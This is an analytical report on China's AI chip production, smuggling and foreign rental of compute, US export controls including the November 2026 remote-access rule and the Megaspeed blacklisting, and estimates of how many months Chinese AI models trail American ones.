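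SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses older deep ultraviolet machines and prints each fine pattern in several passes. This is slow and expensive, and each pass can introduce defects. In its study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

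The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chinese companies expected the rule and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of 2024. That stockpile has since supplied much of Huawei's production, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

### How Huawei makes an Ascend chip

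Huawei plans to produce its best AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, in late 2026. According to its specifications, it does 8-bit arithmetic half as fast as an H100 but has slightly higher memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second.

SMIC first makes the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The previous chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950DT has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to reduce waste, because a defect can ruin a die and a large die is more likely to contain one.

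To illustrate the effect, Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimetres, come out working. With the same density of defects, the share of larger dies that work would be:

yield = 0.7 ^ (area ÷ 137)

That gives a yield of about 18% for a 665-square-millimetre die and 35% for a 400-square-millimetre one. The smaller design would roughly double the working silicon from each wafer (the disc on which a factory makes many dies). SMIC's true yields may be quite different, but the smaller design would still produce more working silicon per wafer.

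Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei got around $500 million of wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, a company that hid the real customer. The November 2026 rule makes this harder to repeat by tightening the checks on manufacturers and packaging companies that handle chips for designers BIS hasn't approved. With less silicon from TSMC, Huawei depends more on SMIC, which is slower. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of wafer production to the finished chip, compared with about three for similar TSMC processes.

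The dies then need memory, which limits output most. Epoch AI assumes that each 950DT made in 2026 has 96 gigabytes in four stacks of HBM. A factory makes each stack by aligning many thin layers of memory and connecting them vertically. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only starting to make HBM in quantity, and a smaller company, XMC, makes about a tenth as much. Together they can supply enough for about 240,000 of these chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis had also predicted that HBM would become Huawei's bottleneck.

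The last step is packaging, in which very fine wiring in a silicon base connects the dies to the memory. A failure here wastes everything in the package. But packaging is a relative strength for China, whose companies have done it for foreign chipmakers for decades, so it isn't the main constraint now.

Because HBM is scarce, Huawei also sells a version of the same processor without it, the Ascend 950PR. This version uses slower, more plentiful memory, and Huawei intends it for reading input, which depends less on memory speed than writing output does. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production in 2026. The last column converts the number of chips to H100e, at about 0.5 for each 950 and 0.76 for each 910C.

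| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this compute depends on foreign HBM, and only about 14% uses HBM made in China. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, because it infers the amounts from unusual revenue increases at two Samsung distributors.

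### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, with the power of 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

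Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, which puts the country's total production at about 1.1 million H100e. If China's total stock doubles to 3.7 million H100e in 2026, as the earlier estimates suggest, domestic factories can supply at most about 60% of the increase. The rest has to come from imports and smuggling.

The 1% figure for 2028 answers a narrower question, which is how much Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI splits the gap between the companies into the amount of usable HBM each has and the amount of compute each gets from a gigabyte of it:

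2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks from 73-fold to 11-fold as Chinese production grows, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold because its processors improve faster than Huawei's. By the end of the period, Huawei produces about 1 million H100e a year and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

Huawei's actual share in 2028 will probably be higher than 1%, because the calculation leaves out smuggled HBM and chips like the 950PR. Another 750,000 such chips would add about 0.4 percentage points. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

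Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving users. With Chinese HBM alone, its output measured by bandwidth rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, similarly estimates Huawei's compute output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These estimates are plausible, but it also says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That can't be right if the starting point is the 2% estimate, since a hundred times 2% is twice Nvidia's output.

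All these comparisons use rated speeds, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their rated speeds in practice than Nvidia's do. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips, with 8,192 in its newest system compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, data travelling between distant chips in the Huawei system has to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the data down.

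DeepSeek's plans suggest that Huawei's Ascend chips are more useful for inference than for training. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to serve users and has no plans to train on them, according to TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg. The order equals half of all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, so the schedule depends on Huawei's production.

### Why some forecasts are more optimistic

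Bernstein Research forecasts that China's capacity to make AI chips will exceed its total demand by 2028, according to Forkast. It expects the share of chips that China makes itself to rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei's AI chip sales are growing from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

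The forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. Huawei's share of the Chinese market can rise quickly when Nvidia is selling almost nothing there, even if Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia in total output. Huawei could hold 55% of that market and still supply few chips, because the market's total supply is small.

But the claim that capacity will exceed demand by 2028 does contradict Epoch AI, because the two make different assumptions about how quickly China can produce HBM in volume. On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese HBM would support about 1 million H100e of Huawei chips in 2028, which is less than China is likely to add from all sources in 2026. That would be enough only if Chinese demand shrank. Demand is now growing, and Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't satisfy customers at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip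 rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

*Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, gives a more optimistic forecast for memory. It forecasts that CXMT will ship the equivalent of HBM3E in 2026, two years after SK Hynix, and puts China one generation behind, while Epoch AI puts it two behind. Either could be right without changing the result much, because being able to make a good HBM stack doesn't mean being able to make tens of millions of them. Epoch AI's model already includes an increase in the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM, from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

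In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, more than ten times its output in 2026. This case assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei's 2030 output would still be only 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

Huawei is also trying to get around its lack of EUV machines by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the two layers. The method already works in phones, and Huawei says it increased the density of its 2026 phone processor by 54%. AI chips are much harder to stack, because they are larger and hotter, and both layers have to be free of defects. If 12% of large dies work, about 1% of randomly matched pairs will. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030,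 about two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a much finer process.

Huawei presented a faster chip roadmap in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still think the company is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China and runs on Ascend chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's compute at 81,000 H100e. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much, which is roughly the amount of compute all of China's chipmakers will produce in 2026.

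Nobody outside Huawei knows exactly which chips are in the buildings. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers inside could use, leaving out one zone with too little cooling for AI servers. They then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and estimated that the buildings hold about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips.

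Each step adds uncertainty, and the 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or about 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. Even at the top of that range, Colossus 2 has about eight times as much compute. Of the other Chinese sites examined closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The search relied on public information, so it may have missed some sites.

The site is still growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 H100e by the end of December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

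### Electricity and construction

China's clearest advantage is electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China as the leader in energy, while a group of countries it calls the "G7+" dominates semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's huge expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the AI gap.

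China's abundant power makes it easier to run inefficient chips. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. An actual H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, though that excludes the rest of its server. A country with expensive or scarce electricity might hesitate to run so many Ascends.

However, China can't turn spare electricity into more chips. If all 3.7 million H100e that China may have at the end of 2026 each used as much power as Horinger's, they would need about 8 gigawatts, or about 70 terawatt-hours a year. China generates more than 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, over twice as much as the United States, so AI would use less than 1% of China's electricity, even with cooling included.

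Space doesn't seem to be the limit either, since only about 76% of the server racks in the Horinger area are reportedly in use. The AI buildings at Huawei's site have taken about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation, which is slower than China's reputation for fast construction would suggest. Satellite images can't show whether the delays came from the building work or from waiting for chips.

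Power shortages can slow the American data-centre build-out but hardly affect China's. Nvidia's 2026 output will need roughly 8 to 11 gigawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment, and most of those chips will go to American data centres. Electricity would become an advantage for China if its supply of chips suddenly improved. The 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would need only about 0.4 gigawatts for the chips themselves, which the Chinese grid could easily supply.

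## How much compute does China obtain through smuggling and foreign rental?

Smugglers had probably moved about 660,000 H100e of restricted chips into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Chinese companies get more compute by renting chips in other countries. Pilz and Khan project that at the end of 2026 they will be using about 670,000 B300e abroad, or roughly 1.7 million H100e.

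Unlike smuggling, renting was generally lawful until 19 November 2026, when a new US rule took effect.

### The known smuggling cases

Epoch AI estimates smuggling both by counting chips that leave legitimate supply chains and by counting chips on sale inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Epoch AI lists twelve alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, taken from US indictments and investigative journalism. The smallest involves six chips and the largest about 80,000. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. The second figure is higher because many of the chips are B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

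Two cases make up about 90% of that compute. Employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, allegedly diverted 141,000 H100e, and the records of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, contain a discrepancy of 111,000 H100e. Prosecutors had not proved either case in court when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, so the "known" cases are mostly allegations.

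The US Justice Department has indicted several Supermicro employees and arrested an executive, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. According to the indictment, this company could not have stored or used so many servers, and most of them went to China. But the indictment specifies only $510 million worth as having arrived there, in April and May 2025. At the average price in this case, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the number in Epoch AI's list.

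Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion reached China. A conviction might not narrow that range much, because prosecutors can show that a scheme was illegal without tracing every server. The firmest number in the list is 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of the total, and comes from a plea deal in a case against the company Hao Global.

### From known cases to a total

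To get from the list to an estimate of all smuggling, Epoch AI has to correct for false or exaggerated allegations and for cases that nobody has discovered:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Its median detection rate is 25%, and its median result is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. These medians imply that a little less than half of the alleged compute, or about 130,000 H100e (530,000 × 0.25), reached China. The table keeps the 130,000 fixed and changes only the detection rate.

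| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, in H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

The detection rate alone therefore accounts for most of the range. Epoch AI gives the upper end of that rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another, but this discrepancy matters much less than whether the rate is 10% or 25%.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover their earlier deals.

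A 25% detection rate means that about 400,000 H100e went undetected, or almost three more cases as large as the Supermicro one. That is a lot to miss, given how few companies build these servers. But the public learned of the Supermicro case long after BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company in the indictment, so other large investigations could be under way now.

### Counting chips on sale in China

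Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and journalists can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One dealer described a single order of 2,000 chips.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips smuggled into China by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Mid-range values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. The true total is probably higher, since a few very large dealers can outsell all the others. The Financial Times reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025, while Washington was blocking sales of the H20.

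Some buyers arrange their own imports without a vendor. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips go through the market and scales up its estimate to include the rest, which gives a total of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply-side one. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

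The lower bound of that interval is higher than the lower bounds of the two estimates behind it (180,000 and 230,000), because a very low draw from one method is usually averaged with an ordinary draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but these methods share some evidence. Five of the twelve cases appear in both estimates, and some of the chips that the Financial Times saw on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval, especially at the low end.

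### Why other estimates are lower

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how much compute was smuggled into China in 2024. ChinaTalk used their figure and added its own estimate for 2025. The table shows the median estimates from Epoch AI's comparison.

| | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
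| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total H100e, as published | 452,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's total is higher than the sum of the two yearly figures above it because it counts each of the roughly 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as one H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, which are much slower.

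Epoch AI's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from assuming more chips and half from assuming faster ones. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. The evidence favours Epoch AI's mix, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most widely available chip on the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment also involves B200s.

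The medians differ by much less than the uncertainty in each one. ChinaTalk's 90% interval runs from 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e, and the CNAS interval for 2024 alone runs from about 20,000 to 800,000 chips. News of a single case, Supermicro, raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

The three estimates do not independently confirm each other, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations.

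### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Customs data offer a check independent of journalists and prosecutors. In Epoch AI's import data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap because the shipments break US rules but not Chinese ones, so an importer in China has less reason to hide them than the exporter does.

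At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or a quarter to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. That share is plausible for a single route. The $3.2 billion also exceeds the $510 million specifically traced to China in the Supermicro indictment, which supports the view that prosecutors have found only part of the trade.

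The gap has other possible causes. If a server travels through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong while China records an import from Malaysia. Some of the servers may not contain restricted chips. The trade data make it more likely that large-scale smuggling occurred, but they can't show how much compute arrived.

These estimates stop at the end of 2025, and what has happened since is unclear. Epoch AI notes that the authorities have disrupted several large operations and that Washington has relaxed its controls on paper. H200 server prices in China tripled in the year to October 2026, which could mean that fewer servers were getting through or just that demand had grown.

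### Renting chips abroad

According to Pilz and Khan, Chinese companies will use 670,000 B300e abroad at the end of 2026, roughly a third of the compute they can access. The study's national ratios imply 26%, but the two figures are consistent if American companies use about 10% more compute than the United States contains. That is likely, because American companies also rent and own chips abroad.

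Pilz and Khan say foreign rental explains ByteDance's lead among Chinese developers. The company can afford to rent on a large scale, and chips abroad have been easier to get than chips in China.

ChinaTalk's earlier, less precise estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up the possible sizes of known projects, including Tencent's and Alibaba's in South-East Asia and data centres in America and Europe, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered projects. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Chip numbers are confirmed for only a few users, such as the Chinese company INF Tech.

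Even that wide interval may be too narrow. ChinaTalk calls rental the most uncertain part of China's compute, but the top of its rental range is only three times the bottom, compared with seven times for smuggling.

Some evidence suggests that the median is about right. Rental makes up 37% of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e, close to Pilz and Khan's estimate of a third. A separate ChinaTalk analysis also estimated that China would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and run its models. Subtracting legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production leaves about 1 million for rental. But the total could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the agreement may be partly luck.

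If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese companies were getting more compute from rental than from any other source. It puts domestic production at 904,000 H100e, and legal imports and smuggling at about 450,000 to 460,000 each.

The distance between China and foreign data centres probably doesn't stop Chinese labs from using rented chips for large training runs. During training, the chips exchange results with each other inside the data centre, and the researchers only need to send in code and data and collect the finished model. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are possible, arguing that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres, but Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

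Rented chips may be more useful for training than smuggled ones. Many are newer, and Nvidia can service them, while ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not help with a large cluster of smuggled chips. But the owner or the US government can cut off access to rented chips at any time.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to tell smuggling from rental. It began as a spin-off from the Chinese gaming company 7Road and bought large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. Renting those chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful, but sending them to China would not have been.

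The suspicion rests mainly on two numbers that Epoch AI takes from a Bloomberg investigation. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is the 50,000 chips in Epoch AI's list. Some of them could have been in storage or in transit to a data centre, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

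The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave an unusual public account of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement. Commerce began the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, while BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

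No charges or court filings were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it is investigating internally, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

In mid-November 2026, the government issued its rule on remote access. It blacklisted Megaspeed the following week.

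### The remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and whether the customer gets access directly or through another company. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs the licence.

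"Significant" means that the chips' combined performance score, on the scale BIS uses for individual chips, is above 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is a low threshold. Serving DeepSeek's most popular model to OpenRouter's customers probably takes at least 1,900 H100s, and a large training run takes many more. Morrison Foerster explains that the total also covers data centres that share work over a network, so a cloud company can't count each building separately.

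The rule has several exceptions and limits:

- Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".
- Shipments already on their way on 19 November have about a month to arrive.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online shop, don't need a licence.
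- BIS decides each application on its merits. It is stricter when a Chinese-owned company wants to buy chips for itself: under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), BIS presumes that it will refuse, even if the buyer is outside China.

The exception for recommender systems may matter most to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on one. Chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, and the US government cannot easily check what a customer is running in a data centre in Malaysia.

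The rule also appears to leave out chips inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and its summary refers to "overseas data centers", so it doesn't obviously cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia. The rule doesn't depend on whose model is running either, so an American provider can still serve DeepSeek's models to its own customers.

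BIS also makes claims, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable, about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Rental was generally permitted before November, but some contracts may still have been unlawful.

By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This suggests companies expect BIS to enforce the rule, although delayed contracts could still go ahead with a licence.

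### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

On 23 November the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and several related companies to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) lists three companies in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. They need a licence for everything that US export rules cover, and the department will normally refuse it. The department cited a significant risk of diversion but didn't say that any had taken place.

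One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). If so, the listing affects one of China's largest AI developers as well as a little-known cloud company.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing could stop Megaspeed from buying AI chips. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that the listing lacks a footnote that usually extends such bans to products made abroad with US technology. That would matter because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that its existing rules on advanced chips already cover foreign-made ones. BIS is probably right, since Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept those controls in force worldwide.

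Either way, the listing came late, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it can't bring back chips that have already gone. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, while President Trump said Lutnick had been careful not to upset China.

### Gaps in enforcement

A company on the Entity List may have subsidiaries that are not on it. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule to extend restrictions automatically to affiliates of listed companies, but suspended it that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. Until then, BIS generally has to find and name each affiliate, as it did with Megaspeed's affiliates.

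Criminal cases are also few compared with the likely size of the trade. According to the joint statement on Megaspeed, the Trump administration has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations. If Epoch AI's estimated detection rate is right, about three-quarters of smuggled compute has never appeared in an indictment or news report.

The remote-access rule could still change, because BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The rule depends on data centres and chip sellers to find out who ultimately owns their customers. The government has not published how many chips Chinese companies rent, how many data centres have applied for licences or how many applications it intends to approve. Congress may add controls within weeks. Supporters of three bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, hope to attach them to the annual defence legislation.

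## How far do Chinese models trail American ones, and does compute explain it?

The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months, depending on the test. Six or seven months is a fair central figure for 2026. A shortage of compute probably explains part of the lag, but a tenfold shortage should cause a much longer one. Chinese labs seem to make up most of the difference by using methods other labs have already worked out and by training on the outputs of American models.

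### Measuring a lag in months

Frontier lag is the time between the first model reaching a level of ability and the first Chinese model reaching it. Measuring it requires a single scale of ability, so Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

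Small differences in score can change the lag a lot. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in late March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed that score on 25 July, a lag of four months. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, released between September and December, all scored about 145. They missed o3's score by only about 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but by then the lag at o3's level had grown to more than seven months.

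Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and early 2026, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Every model at the frontier during that time was American.

Another method is to measure the gap in points and convert it into months. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, though, an 8-point gap converts to nearly seven months.

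Both figures can be right, because American scores rise in jumps. When a new model gains 5 points, it reaches every level between the old score and the new one on the same day, so the lag at each of those levels is counted from that day. Counting from release dates therefore gives a shorter lag than converting the gap in points into time. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the open-weight lag is a good guide to China's, though it leaves out closed Chinese models.

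### Government tests of Chinese models

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It concluded that the model was roughly level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and looks for the values that best fit the results:

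chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It then puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. An eight-month lag can therefore make a large difference in practice.

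Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on cyber tasks. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer simulated attacks.

The newest results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks and matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that used photos of furniture assembly.

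| Tester | Ability tested | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | Chinese models, 2023 to early 2026 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Overall | Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
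| UK AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning | Open-weight models, September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why benchmarks can understate the gap

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that developers could not have trained on, found a lag of eight months. These precautions matter because a lab can tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on the answers.

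The table shows some of CAISI's scores.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, public science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, public software tasks | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench, private software tasks | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |

Some of the difference between the public and private tests is a ceiling effect, because a test has too few hard questions to separate two models that both score above 90%. But that can't explain the software results. DeepSeek's model trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test, where both had room to improve, and by 34 points on the private one. Tuning to the public test is a likely cause, although the two tests also involve different kinds of work.

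Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the export controls, so it isn't neutral, but its cyber results for GLM-5.2 closely match the British ones.

Comparing only publicly available models also understates the gap. Most estimates of the lag start from the day an American model becomes public, although its developer may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was offered only to selected organisations, scored 57% in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 38%, and China's GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Leaving out Mythos Preview would therefore have missed about half of the gap on this test.

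### Why preference rankings show a smaller gap

The gap almost disappears in rankings based on what users prefer. On Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, or building the visible parts of websites, when it was released in July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that the American lead was nearly gone.

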